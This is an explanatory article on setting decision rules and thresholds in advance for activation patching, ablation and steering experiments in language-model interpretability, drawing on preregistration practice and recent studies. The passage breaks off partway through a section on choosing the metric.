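# Setting decision criteria in advance for causal interventions in interpretability research

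## What patching and steering experiments measure, and why a rule is set beforehand

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks, particularly language models, produce their outputs. The most direct way to learn what a model's internal parts do is to change something inside the model while it runs and measure the effect on the output. For instance, changing one internal state might move the model 40 per cent of the way from one answer to another. Researchers then have to decide whether 40 per cent supports the claim under test, counts against it or settles nothing. A decision rule specifies in writing which results lead to each conclusion. Writing the rule before the test prevents researchers from adjusting it to fit the result.

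Most studies that apply such rules to the internals of language models are preprints from 2026, several of them by single authors, so their findings are still preliminary.

### Inside a language model

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. A model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates that vector in a series of layers. An activation is a vector that the network computes internally while processing an input. The successive activations at one token position form the residual stream at that position, and each layer adds to it.

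Each layer has two main components. The first, attention, copies information to each position from earlier positions, but never from later ones. It has several heads that run in parallel, and each head has its own pattern of what it copies and from where. The second, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), then transforms the state at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final state into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

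### One patching experiment, step by step

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run and measures the change in output. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool that brings the method to people outside machine learning, explains it with two prompts that differ only in the landmark. After "The Eiffel Tower is in" the model predicts "Paris", and after "The Colosseum is in" it predicts "Rome". The experiment takes three runs and looks for the place between input and output where the model's processing of the two prompts comes to differ in a way that decides the city.

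The model first processes the Eiffel Tower prompt while the researcher stores its activations. This is called the clean run because its input produces the behaviour under study, here the answer "Paris". The model then processes the Colosseum prompt without intervention. This corrupted run supplies the baseline scores for "Paris" and "Rome". In the third run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces the activation at one layer and one token position with the one stored from the clean run. All later computation that depends on that position then uses the replacement.

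The last step is to compare scores. Suppose, in an invented example, that the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome" is +5 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −1 in the patched run. The patch has closed 3 of the 9 points between the clean and corrupted runs, a recovery of one third, but the model still answers "Rome". Other patches change the answer. When Lincroft and colleagues put the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" into a prompt about the Colosseum, the prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

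Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field, place experiments of this kind within causal mediation analysis, a body of methods for measuring how much of a cause's influence passes through an intermediate step. The quantity of interest is the indirect effect of a component V on some metric m:

IE = m(V = v | X = x) − m(do(V = v′) | X = x)

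Here x is the input, v is the value V normally takes on that input, v′ is the value the experimenter substitutes, and "do" marks the intervention. In the example, x is the Colosseum prompt, v′ comes from the Eiffel Tower run and m is the logit difference, so the indirect effect is −4 − (−1) = −3. The negative sign means that the patch raised the logit difference. A diagram in the same survey subtracts in the opposite order, which would give +3, so a written rule has to specify the order of subtraction.

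### Ablation, steering and probes

Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. This changes only v′ in the formula above, but Mueller and colleagues warn that the choice of v′ strongly affects which components look influential. The state at "Colosseum" may encode that the text is English, that its subject is a building, and that the building stands in Rome. Setting the state to zero removes all of these facts, and losing any of them could damage the answer. A patch from the Eiffel Tower prompt leaves what the prompts share mostly intact, and so isolates the difference between the landmarks.

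Steering adds a chosen direction to an activation. If h is the activation, v a direction and α a strength, the model continues its run with

h + αv

in place of h. Researchers commonly compute v from examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* describes one standard recipe: run the model on pairs of inputs, one ending in an answer that shows the behaviour and one in an answer that does not, subtract the second activation from the first, and average the differences. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) the average runs over 250 examples by default. A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative α away from it.

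A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some property, such as the city or the language of the text, from stored activations, without changing them. If a probe succeeds on new examples, the information is present, but the model may not use it. Reading a state and testing its effect can give different results, as they did in the Eiffel Tower demonstration. Lincroft and colleagues also read the layer-20 state at "Tower" with the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to an intermediate layer. The logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third, although moving that same state was enough to make the model answer "Paris."

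Interventions can test whether a model uses an activation, and what a patch shows depends on which run the activation comes from. If patching a clean activation into a corrupted run restores the behaviour, that activation was sufficient for it in that context. If patching a corrupted activation into a clean run destroys the behaviour, the clean activation was necessary in that context. Ablation also tests necessity. Steering tests sufficiency in a weaker sense. It shows that a direction can drive the output at a given strength, but the unsteered model may reach the same behaviour by another route.

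A component can easily be necessary for an output without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. Suppose a late component produces "Paris" only when two earlier components, A and B, both carry the clean information. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run has no effect because B is still wrong, yet corrupting A in the clean run breaks the answer. If instead either A or B is enough, restoring A recovers the answer, and corrupting A does no harm because B still carries the clean information. An unchanged output therefore doesn't establish that the relevant information was elsewhere, as Lincroft and colleagues interpret it, because the patched component may have been one of such a pair.

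### From a number to a claim

The recovery of one third in the invented example fits several explanations, and the figure alone cannot distinguish between them. The patched state may encode the city, or it may contribute to the choice along with other states. The patch may also have merely disrupted the model's knowledge of the Colosseum. That could lower the logit for "Rome" by three points, which would raise the logit difference as much as a three-point gain for "Paris".

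In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) studied cases in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign in a long calculation but does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. They tested five open models on two tasks, matrix determinants and integration by parts. To locate the error, they measured the written sign's lead over the opposite sign at each layer. In 70 to 100 per cent of confirmed errors, depending on model and task, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the network. They then subtracted a direction associated with the sign from the residual stream and counted how many errors flipped to the right sign.

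Success at locating a decision did not track success at changing it. Across the ten combinations of model and task, the intervention flipped between 4 and 93 per cent of errors. The highest figure comes from a small sample, 13 of 14 integration errors in Llama-3.3-70B. In Phi-4, 97 per cent of determinant errors peaked late, but the same intervention flipped almost none of them. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to about fifteen layers writing the sign redundantly and with a wide margin. A high location score was good evidence of where a decision was made, but a claim about control needed its own test. The closest precedent Agarwal and colleagues name is work by Hase and colleagues, who found that locating a fact in a model did not predict where edits to its weights would succeed.

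*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a patching result as an average over a population of tests, defined by the prompt pairs and by either a fixed set of components or a method of sampling them. The same average over a different population would support a claim with a different scope. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), a call for shared guidelines, lists the choice of corrupted prompt among the pitfalls of patching and recommends testing on several prompt distributions.

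Even a large effect can mislead. The position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which patching along a direction changed the output, although the behaviour may not normally have depended on that direction. It recommends that researchers state the assumptions under which a measured effect justifies a causal claim, and test at least one of them.

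### The parts of a decision rule

A decision rule specifies which claim each possible number would support, before anyone has seen the actual number. The table gives an example for the landmark experiment, with invented thresholds. Later sections discuss how to choose real ones.

| Part | In the landmark experiment |
|---|---|
| Claim | For prompts of this form, the layer-20 state at the landmark's last token is sufficient to change which city the model names |
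| Quantity | Average recovery of the logit difference between the two cities, over 200 prompt pairs that nobody has used before |
| Threshold | An average recovery of at least 0.5 |
| Control comparison | The same patch with a state from another landmark in the corrupted prompt's own city, which carries no information about the new city; the real patch must recover at least 0.3 more |
| Outcomes | Threshold and control margin both met: support. Recovery below 0.1, in an experiment shown able to detect a known effect: evidence against. Anything else: undecided, and reported as undecided |

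The last row is the easiest to leave out. Without it, a researcher who gets a recovery of 0.3 has to decide what it means after seeing it, with every incentive to be generous. Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Patching the Protocol*, describe protocols that settle this in advance. Their experiments are outside interpretability. A language model proposes rules for factory scheduling, worker payments and task assignment, and a program checks them. But the frozen protocols have the parts that a patching study needs. Each lists numbered criteria with thresholds and says in advance what follows from each result, including failure. Each also compares the model with a random proposer on the same budget. Results in a "gray band" between success and failure may not be reported as wins.

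*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), which uses probes to look for intermediate values in a model's calculations, shows such categories in use. One preregistered check measured how much accuracy the model gained over four loops of computation on a set of mathematics problems. The gain was 16.5 points, and the check passed. On variants of the problems the gain was 6.4 points, below the threshold of 8.25, and the study recorded the outcome as "UNCLEAR". It would be easy to present a gain of 6.4 points as a success to readers who never saw the threshold. A third check was unscorable because its sanity test did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

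*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, makes a general case for setting numerical thresholds in advance. If a claim misses its threshold, it has failed in a specific way, and its author can't quietly replace it with a weaker claim that fits the data. According to the paper, three of the project's most useful results came from such failures. This safeguard weakens as the threshold gets easier to meet, and a threshold that almost any intervention would meet offers no protection, even if it was set in advance.

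### Exploring, confirming and the role of chance

Most interpretability projects begin without a claim precise enough to test. A researcher patches every layer at every token position, looks for large effects and forms a hypothesis about them. The field needs this exploratory work. Confirmatory work tests an existing hypothesis on data that could contradict it.

Researchers can mistake chance for an effect when they use the same results to choose a location and to test it. Suppose a researcher sweeps over 32 layers and 8 token positions, 256 tests in all, in a model where none of these locations matters. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, about 13 will appear to show an effect. The strongest of these will pass a test on the same prompts, because the researcher chose it for its results on those prompts, but it would most likely fade on new ones. Even when an effect is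 real, the largest value in a sweep tends to overstate it.

Chance affects the results through the sample of prompts. A model given the same prompt and the same patch ordinarily returns the same scores, but a study uses only some of the many prompts it could have used, and another set would have given a somewhat different average.

Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017), in *The Preregistration Revolution*, distinguish postdiction from prediction and argue that ordinary statistical tests are valid only for prediction. A result with a 5 per cent chance of arising by accident is surprising from a single test but unremarkable among 200. Researchers can correct for the number of tests only if they know it. The data may also have influenced choices that never became formal tests, such as which examples to exclude or which measure to report, and nobody can count the analyses that a different result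 would have prompted. Good faith doesn't prevent these problems, because people who have seen an outcome tend to believe they expected it. According to *Preregistration of exploratory research*, which is about biomedicine, many published articles nonetheless claim to have discovered and confirmed a phenomenon in the same experiment.

The usual solution is to split the data. Researchers explore one part freely and leave the other, the test split, unseen until the hypothesis and decision rule are final, then analyse it once. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, used a discovery batch of 1,000 cases to choose the layers, the sign direction and the pass thresholds. They froze those choices in git (a system that keeps a history of changes to files) and reserved 2,253 new cases for the causal tests. Of the 29 preregistered checks, 23 passed, and they report the six that failed.

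When data are easy to collect, Nosek and colleagues recommend a simpler method for laboratories that run several experiments a week. The laboratory treats the first run as exploratory, then uses its design and analysis script as the plan for a second run on new material. This method suits interpretability research because running a new set of prompts often takes only minutes of computing.

A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range computed from a sample by a method whose ranges would contain the true value 95 per cent of the time over many repeated samples. Decision rules often use this interval instead of the average alone. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, took the cases in which a model wrote a plus and measured how strongly a given layer pushed towards that plus. If the interval lay wholly above zero, they classed the layer as an amplifier of whatever sign the model was writing.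 If it lay wholly below zero, they classed the layer as a "stamp" that pushes towards minus regardless of that sign. If it included zero, they classed the layer as "indeterminate". One layer of Mistral-Small averaged −0.14 on determinant errors but was classed as indeterminate because its interval included zero.

Power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a stated size if it exists. It affects what a researcher may conclude from finding no effect. Lincroft and colleagues compared their teaching tool with an existing one in a study of 61 people and found no detectable difference in what the two groups had learned. They report neither an advantage nor an equivalence, because the study could have missed a difference smaller than the size it had the power to detect. Similarly, a patch that appears to do nothing may have an effect too small for the experiment to detect.

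*A critique of using the labels confirmatory and exploratory* points out that these labels combine two separate matters, whether the hypothesis came before the data and whether the analysis did. A researcher can plan an analysis in detail without a hypothesis. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* avoids this problem by using finer labels, which distinguish analyses with thresholds frozen before the run, analyses whose rule was fixed in code without a frozen plan, post-hoc analyses for which the researchers wrote a rule for interpreting the result before seeing it, and pilots with no rule. Readers can then decide how much to discount each result.

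### From drug trials to activations

Preregistration is a dated record of hypotheses, methods and decision rules made before the results are seen. Medicine was the first field to adopt it on a large scale, out of concern that researchers and sponsors published flattering trials and left others unpublished. A 1997 United States law required a public registry of trials of drugs for serious diseases. The registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened to the public in February 2000, according to its *Background* page. Registration remained largely voluntary until journals applied pressure. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its 11 member journals would consider a trial only if its investigators had registered it by the time they began enrolling patients. The rule applied to trials starting after 1 July 2005.

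The editors soon found that a completed registration form could still be uninformative. In *Update on Trials Registration*, De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005) complained that some companies had entered "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name. They adopted a minimum of 20 items, including the target sample size and the primary outcome, with the time at which investigators would measure it. Their example of an outcome, "blood pressure at 12 months", already has the form of a quantity in a decision rule.

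Psychology adopted preregistration later. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, recount that parapsychologists used a prototype of the registered report long before mainstream psychology did. In a registered report, a journal reviews the question and method and accepts the paper in principle before the results exist. By the time Nosek and colleagues wrote, dozens of journals offered the format, and the Open Science Framework (OSF), a general registry, held more than 7,000 registrations. A later section discusses how well preregistration works.

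In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research published causal scrubbing, a formal method for testing an explicit hypothesis about a model's internals. Plans that are dated and include pass marks are more recent, and most examples are from 2026. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), on how models represent quantities, registered its hypotheses and success criteria on OSF and reports null results on five hypotheses in as much detail as its positive result. In one experiment, the registered prompt format produced chance-level answers, so the study switched to a format with labelled options and reports the original format's failure as a finding. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) preregistered two sets of follow-up tests and lists the analyses that were not preregistered.

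*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) goes furthest in committing in advance to act on unwelcome results. Every paid experiment had a dated plan that already set out what would follow from a null or adverse result. Two of these provisions were applied. One stopped work on a predictor and the other blocked a further experiment, though the researchers write that they would have preferred otherwise.

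## Turning a claim into a quantity with a threshold

The claim "this component carries the behaviour" is too vague to test because it does not specify which prompts it covers, what replaces the component's activation or how to measure the behaviour.

Amir Asiaee, a biostatistician, offers a common form for such claims in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*. The researcher states a distribution of inputs, D, a distribution of interventions, Π, and a score Y that lies between 0 and 1 for every input and intervention. The claim then concerns one number, the average score over everything the two distributions cover:

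θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

In a patching experiment, X is a pair of clean and corrupted prompts, and I is the set of components whose clean activations the researcher restores. Π is either one fixed set or a rule for picking sets.

Asiaee applies this form to two kinds of claim. The first is that a simpler object, such as a pruned network, responds to interventions as the full model does. The score is the agreement between the two, and the average score is the fidelity. The second is that a component inside the full model supports a behaviour, and the usual score is recovery.

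Adding a threshold, such as θ ≥ 0.90, makes it possible for the claim to fail. Because an experiment only estimates θ, the rule must also specify whether the estimate or the lower end of its confidence interval has to reach the threshold. Asiaee uses the lower end, and the result can then depend on how the interval is computed. One experiment tested GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task, which involves completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Restoring three attention heads gave an average recovery of 0.964 over 2,000 tests. An interval based only on the number of tests and the range of the score extended about 0.070 either way, so its lower end was just below 0.90. An interval that also accounted for the low variation in scores extended about 0.005 either way, so its lower end was well above 0.90.

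### The recovery formula

The recovery of one third in the landmark example came from this formula:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 1.8 in the patched run. The patch raised the score by 2.8 of the 4.0 gap between the corrupted and clean runs, a recovery of 0.70. A recovery of 0 means the patch did not change the score, and a recovery of 1 means the patched run scored the same as the clean run.

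Dividing by the gap makes prompt pairs comparable, but it can produce extreme values when the gap is small. If the clean score is 0.2 and the corrupted score is 0.1, a patch that raises the score by 0.3 has a recovery of 3, and a few such pairs can dominate an average. A researcher can exclude pairs below a minimum gap, or divide the total change by the total gap instead of averaging the separate recoveries. These choices can reverse a conclusion. If one pair has a gap of 4.0 and a change of 2.8, and another has a gap of 1.0 and a change of 0.1, the average of the two recoveries is 0.40, but the total change divided by the total gap is 0.58. With a threshold of 0.50, the claim passes only under the second calculation.

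### What clipping hides

Asiaee clips extreme recovery values, counting any below 0 as 0 and any above 1 as 1. The method's simplest guarantees require a bounded score. Asiaee adds that extreme values may reflect activations unlike those the model normally produces, rather than meaningful effects.

Clipping also changes the quantity. Suppose a patch has a recovery of 1.0 on half of the prompt pairs and −0.8 on the other half. Its average recovery is 0.10, but the clipped average is 0.50, because the pairs on which the patch did harm now count as having no effect. The problem is worse for interventions with no average effect. A patch that raises the score by 0.4 of the gap on half of the pairs and lowers it by 0.4 on the other half averages zero without clipping and 0.20 with it. A clipped average cannot be negative, so random variation alone pushes it upwards.

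Negative scores occur in practice. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports unclipped faithfulness scores from −0.85 to 0.42 for circuits in GPT-2 on variants of the indirect-object task. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism for a behaviour, and faithfulness measures how well the circuit reproduces the behaviour of the whole model. Clipping would record the worst of these failures as zero.

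Clipping hides overshoot at the upper end of the range. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found heads in GPT-2 Small that make the correct name less likely. A circuit that leaves these heads out can score higher than the full model, and clipping would record this as a perfect match. Whether it should count as a success depends on the claim. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note that researchers use "faithfulness" both for finding the parts that help a model perform a task and for finding every part that affects its performance, helpful or not. They therefore use two measures. One rewards higher scores without limit, and the other penalises any distance from 1, above or below. They also note that bounding either measure in advance would lose information.

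A wider range, such as −1 to 2, would be a reasonable compromise, as long as the researcher fixes it beforehand and reports how many scores reached its ends. However, widening the range reduces precision. The width of the simpler of Asiaee's two intervals grows in proportion to the range, so tripling the range requires about nine times as many tests to keep the interval the same width.

### The mix of inputs and interventions

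Changing Π changes the claim, as Asiaee shows with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The explanation being tested was a reduced version of the network that kept the half of one hidden layer's 512 units whose activations varied most. Each test replaced the values of some of the kept units with their values on a different image, made the same replacement in the original network, and checked whether both networks then predicted the same digit.

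The reduced network agreed with the original in 99.0 per cent of tests when each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but in only 68.9 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent. Its fidelity depends on how strong the interventions are, and it meets a threshold of 0.90 only in the first case. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several intervention distributions, some weak and some strong.

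The inputs matter as much. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, an automatic method found a circuit using sentences with two people. The circuit scored 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. An average over both kinds of sentence would mostly reflect the proportion of each. The corrupted prompt also helps to define the task. If it replaces a name with a random one, as in an example from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, the experiment measures how the model chooses the right name over a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name.

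### Thresholds from changing the input

Once the quantity is fixed, the researcher needs a reason for choosing a particular threshold. Recovery is measured relative to the effect of changing the prompt, so a value of 0.50 means that the patch had half that effect. This comparison makes the number easier to interpret, but it doesn't settle which fraction is enough. The fraction also depends on how the prompts differ. If the corrupted prompt changes the topic as well as the name, the denominator includes the effects of both changes, and a patch that restores only the name will recover a smaller fraction.

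For steering, the equivalent is to ask for the behaviour in the prompt. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) made this comparison on four language models in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*. They tried to steer the models towards ten simple topics, such as chess, coffee and San Francisco, on open-ended prompts, and measured how often the topic appeared and how coherent the text was. The internal interventions often made the text less coherent and did worse than prompting. Bhalla and colleagues also warn that steering strengths are not comparable between methods, so they compare interventions by how far each one moves the activation.

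Prompting is a sensible threshold for a claim about control, since anyone who wants to control a model could write a prompt instead. It is a poor threshold for a claim about mechanism, because a direction may represent a topic inside the model and still be harder to use than a written instruction.

### Thresholds from random circuits

A high score may be easy to reach. In Asiaee's digit network, a reduced version that kept a random half of the units still agreed with the original in 95.4 per cent of tests under light swapping. It also met the 0.90 threshold, so meeting that threshold is not evidence of a good choice of units.

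Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, build this comparison into the test. They draw 100 random circuits by tracing random paths through the model from input to output until each circuit reaches a chosen size. They measure how far each circuit's task scores are from the full model's. A candidate passes their sufficiency test if they can conclude, at the 5 per cent significance level, that it is closer to the model than at least 90 per cent of random circuits. With 100 random circuits, the candidate has to be closer than at least 96 of them. A companion test, partial necessity, requires that removing the candidate does more damage than removing a random circuit.

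Beating random circuits shows that the candidate does better than an arbitrary circuit would, but not that it is good in absolute terms. A circuit can beat nearly all random ones and still reproduce little of the behaviour.

The difficulty also depends on which random circuits the researcher draws. A larger random circuit is more likely to contain the candidate, and at full size it is the model itself, which no candidate can beat. Shi and colleagues examined four circuits that other researchers had found in trained models. The indirect-object circuit and a circuit for choosing a year later than a given one were both significantly closer to the model than random circuits with 90 per cent of the model's connections. Two circuits from smaller models, one for continuing repeated text and one for completing documentation in Python code, beat random circuits with 30 per cent of the connections.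 In the partial necessity test, all four candidates did more damage than random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits came from the whole model, the documentation circuit no longer did more damage.

Such a comparison can fail. For the indirect-object and year circuits, replacing only the candidate circuit's activations did more damage than replacing those of the entire model. This did not happen when Shi and colleagues set activations to zero instead of patching them from a corrupted prompt. They concluded that a circuit can't be judged solely by the damage from removing it.

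### Thresholds from preserved behaviour

If an explanation were complete, the parts it names would reproduce the model's behaviour without the rest. Wang and colleagues tested their account of the indirect-object task in this way. The full model's logit for the correct name exceeded its logit for the other name by 3.56 on average. Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 attention heads and replaced the activations of all other heads with averages taken over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserve the grammar but remove the information needed for the task. They then applied three criteria:

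- Faithfulness: the circuit performs the task as well as the whole model.
- Completeness: the circuit contains every part that the model uses for the task.
- Minimality: the circuit contains no irrelevant parts.

Faithfulness alone would accept some bad explanations. The whole model, for example, is perfectly faithful to itself, and the minimality criterion rules it out. Completeness matters because GPT-2 Small has backup heads, which start copying the correct name only when an ablation disables the heads that normally do so. A circuit that omits the backups could perform the task and still lead to wrong predictions about what happens when heads are disabled. Wang and colleagues report that their circuit improved on a simpler faithful one but failed the most demanding tests.

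Full preservation of the model's performance is a natural target, but researchers still have to choose a tolerance. In their equivalence test, Shi and colleagues require the circuit to have a 40 to 60 per cent chance of outscoring the full model on a random input. The test measures only how often the circuit outscores the model, not by how much, so a circuit that scores slightly lower on every input fails, while one that scores far too high on half of the inputs and far too low on the other half passes. Shi and colleagues also tested whether removing the circuit leaves any trace of the model's performance, and whether the circuit contains connections that could be removed without consequence. Two artificial circuits, built into models by hand, passed all three tests. The circuit for repeated text passed two, the documentation circuit passed one, and the indirect-object and year circuits passed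 none. About 20 per cent of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the year circuit, could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

These passes are weaker evidence than they seem because, in the first two tests, a circuit passes unless the test detects a problem, and a small sample makes detection less likely. Shi and colleagues did not study how often the tests would miss a real discrepancy.

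Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* measures how well performance is preserved when testing more detailed hypotheses. A hypothesis about what each part of a model computes implies that some activations are interchangeable. Suppose a model receives several numbers, and the hypothesis is that one component only checks whether the first number is greater than 3. The component should then do the same thing for a first number of 5 as for 8, so a researcher can swap its activation on one input for its activation on the other. If a component is irrelevant under the hypothesis, the researcher can take its activation from any input. The algorithm makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows, choosing at random, and compares average performance with that of the untouched model. If the hypothesis is accurate, performance should barely change.

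Redwood Research acknowledges that the test cannot eliminate every incorrect hypothesis. A vague hypothesis, such as that the model uses its whole input somehow, allows no swaps, so the model performs exactly as before. The share of behaviour preserved is therefore informative only alongside how much the hypothesis allowed the researcher to change. Asiaee's results on the indirect-object task raise a similar problem. A circuit of 13 heads had a recovery of 0.972, against 0.964 for just the three heads that copy the name. Both meet a threshold of 0.90 or 0.95, so meeting either threshold is not evidence that the other ten heads belong in the explanation.

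### The smallest effect that matters, and convention

A threshold can also come from the purpose of the research. If a company wants to use a steering direction to stop a model from giving a certain kind of answer, the largest failure rate it can tolerate determines the smallest useful effect. This is the best way to justify a threshold for a claim about use, because the consequences of being wrong are known. They rarely are for claims about mechanism, so researchers have to judge whether a component that accounts for 8 per cent of a behaviour is worth including in an explanation. Similarly, a difference of half a logit has no obvious importance until someone works out how many answers it would change.

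Researchers often use round numbers when they have no better basis for a threshold. Asiaee tests fidelity against 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, and Shi and colleagues use the 5 per cent significance level that is conventional across the sciences. A conventional threshold makes studies easier to compare and leaves researchers less room to pick a figure that suits their data. But it gives no reason to think that an explanation with a fidelity of 0.91 is adequate and one with 0.89 is not.

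### A hypothetical study of a sentiment direction

An invented study shows how these reasons combine. Suppose exploratory work suggests that one direction in a model's residual stream is the main carrier of sentiment in film reviews. The researcher writes pairs of reviews that differ only in sentiment, one favourable and one unfavourable, and prompts the model to label each. The behaviour score is the logit for "positive" minus the logit for "negative". The clean run uses the favourable review and the corrupted run uses the unfavourable one. In the third run, the researcher gives the model the unfavourable review again and adds the direction, at a fixed strength, to the model's activations at one layer.

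The quantity is the average recovery over new pairs of reviews, computed with the steered score in place of the patched score. It measures the share of the effect of rewriting the review that the direction reproduces. The researcher leaves it unclipped, because an intervention that pushes the model the wrong way should count against the claim.

The threshold is 0.50, for two reasons. First, something that produced less than half of the effect could hardly be called its "main carrier". Second, 0.50 is roughly where the model's answer changes. If the model typically scores +3 on favourable reviews and −3 on unfavourable ones, a recovery of 0.50 brings the score to zero, and anything higher turns "negative" into "positive". The second reason holds only if the two scores are about equally far from zero. With the earlier figures of 3.0 and −1.0, the answer would change at a recovery of 0.25. The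 researcher should therefore check the typical scores on exploratory data before adopting the threshold.

The equivalence range, within which the effect is too small to matter, is ±0.10. Suppose that in the exploratory data, rewording a review without changing its sentiment moves the score up or down by about a tenth of the gap. A direction whose average effect falls within the range then moves the score no more than an irrelevant rewording does. The range includes negative values because a small effect of the wrong sign is equally unimportant, and measuring such effects also requires unclipped scores.

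Neither reason is precise enough to justify choosing 0.50 over 0.45, or 0.10 over 0.08. But they do rule out 0.20 as a threshold for a "main carrier", and they are specific enough for a critic to dispute. A later section states what the study would conclude from each possible result, including those between 0.10 and 0.50.

### McCann's four thresholds

A strict threshold can still fail to test anything, as one study with preset thresholds shows. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, Jordan McCann, an independent researcher, analysed a transformer with about 104,000 parameters that reads sequences of brackets. At each position, the model outputs the bracket's type, its nesting depth, and whether the sequence is valid so far. McCann set four thresholds before the analysis, each meant to catch a different way an explanation of the network could be wrong.

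| Check | Required | Result on the original network | Result on four retrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: average divergence between predicted and actual output probabilities | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174, missed | 0.000024 to 0.000190, three of four passed |
| Weights: largest mean squared difference after alignment | Below 0.001 | 0, by construction | 0.264 to 0.298, all failed |
| Patching: correlation between predicted and measured effects | Above 0.99 | 0.9996, by construction | 0.52 to 0.69, all failed |
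| Ablation: correlation between predicted and measured losses | Above 0.99 | 0.9997, by construction | Same measurement as patching |

McCann gives reasons for the first two figures. The behaviour threshold is low enough that doubling the test set should reveal no new disagreements, and the weight threshold is about 1% of a typical weight. There is no comparable argument for choosing 0.99 over, say, 0.95. A correlation also ignores scale, so predictions that were all half the measured values would still correlate perfectly with them.

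Three of the four checks could not fail on the original network. McCann had planned to compile an explanation from a handwritten program, but the compiler was unavailable, and a compiled program might have described its author's ideas more than the network anyway. McCann instead used the trained network itself as the explanation, with some weights merged and labels attached to its parts, so the difference between the explanation's weights and the network's was zero.

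The patching and ablation checks also became automatic because attribution patching, which McCann first used to predict each component's effect, was unreliable. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient (the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes) by the size of the replacement, so it is accurate only if that rate stays about the same over the whole replacement. In a fully trained network it often does not. Across five networks, the correlations between predicted and measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59, and three were negative.

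McCann then switched to integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at many points, here 32, between the component's average activation and its actual one. The correlations rose above 0.9995. But the average gradient over the whole path, multiplied by the path's length, equals the total change in output, apart from a small numerical error. Integrated gradients therefore calculates the effect of replacing an activation with its average, which is the same effect the experiment measured. The new method is a much better tool, with a correlation of 0.98 on Pythia-70m, a public language model, against 0.05 for attribution patching. But its agreement with the measurement doesn't test the explanation, and McCann warns readers not to count these passes as evidence.

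Only the behaviour check could fail, and it missed its threshold by a factor of 1.74. McCann reports this as a near miss and keeps the original threshold. Most of the excess comes from the nesting-depth output, where the network splits its probability between neighbouring depths. Even this check tests less than its definition suggests. It compared the network's output with the correct answers, so it measures task performance, and a network with quite different internals could pass it. McCann had also changed the training method after finding that the planned one would keep errors too high to meet the threshold.

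The tests on retrained networks were more informative. McCann trained four more networks from different random starting points, with the original's input and output weights, and used the effects of components in the original to predict the effects of the corresponding components in each new network. Across ten components, the correlations ranged from 0.52 to 0.69. Three of the four networks also passed the behaviour check, so networks that behaved almost identically differed in how much they relied on corresponding parts. This result counts against the claim that the explanation carries over from one network to another, but it does not show whether the explanation was right about the original.

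A threshold tests an explanation only if a wrong explanation could miss it. McCann could have attached false labels to every part of the original network and still scored 0.9996, above the threshold of 0.99, because the labels were not used in the calculation. A researcher can check for this problem before the real test by putting a deliberately wrong explanation through the same procedure. McCann did this for the behaviour and weight checks, using a decoy network that merged neighbouring nesting depths. The decoy's divergence was 0.226, almost a thousand times that of the real network on the same samples, and it failed the weight check as well. A decoy would have passed the two correlation checks, because both the prediction and the measurement would have come from the decoy.

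## Fixing the metric, layer, strength and sample size before the test

A threshold does little to constrain the result if the researcher can still change how the number is calculated. A patching study that could use any of three metrics, two kinds of corrupted prompt, two patching directions and three sizes of layer window has 36 possible analyses of one claim. Each is defensible, and some may pass the threshold while others fail. Freezing a choice means writing down its value, or a rule that determines its value, before seeing the test results.

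### The metric

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared two common metrics, the probability of the correct answer and the logit difference. In one experiment, they gave GPT-2 XL factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", added noise to the subject, and restored the MLP outputs five layers at a time. The last token of the subject had 1.74 times the effect of its middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 0.77 times when they measured the logit difference, so the metric alone determined which position looked more important.

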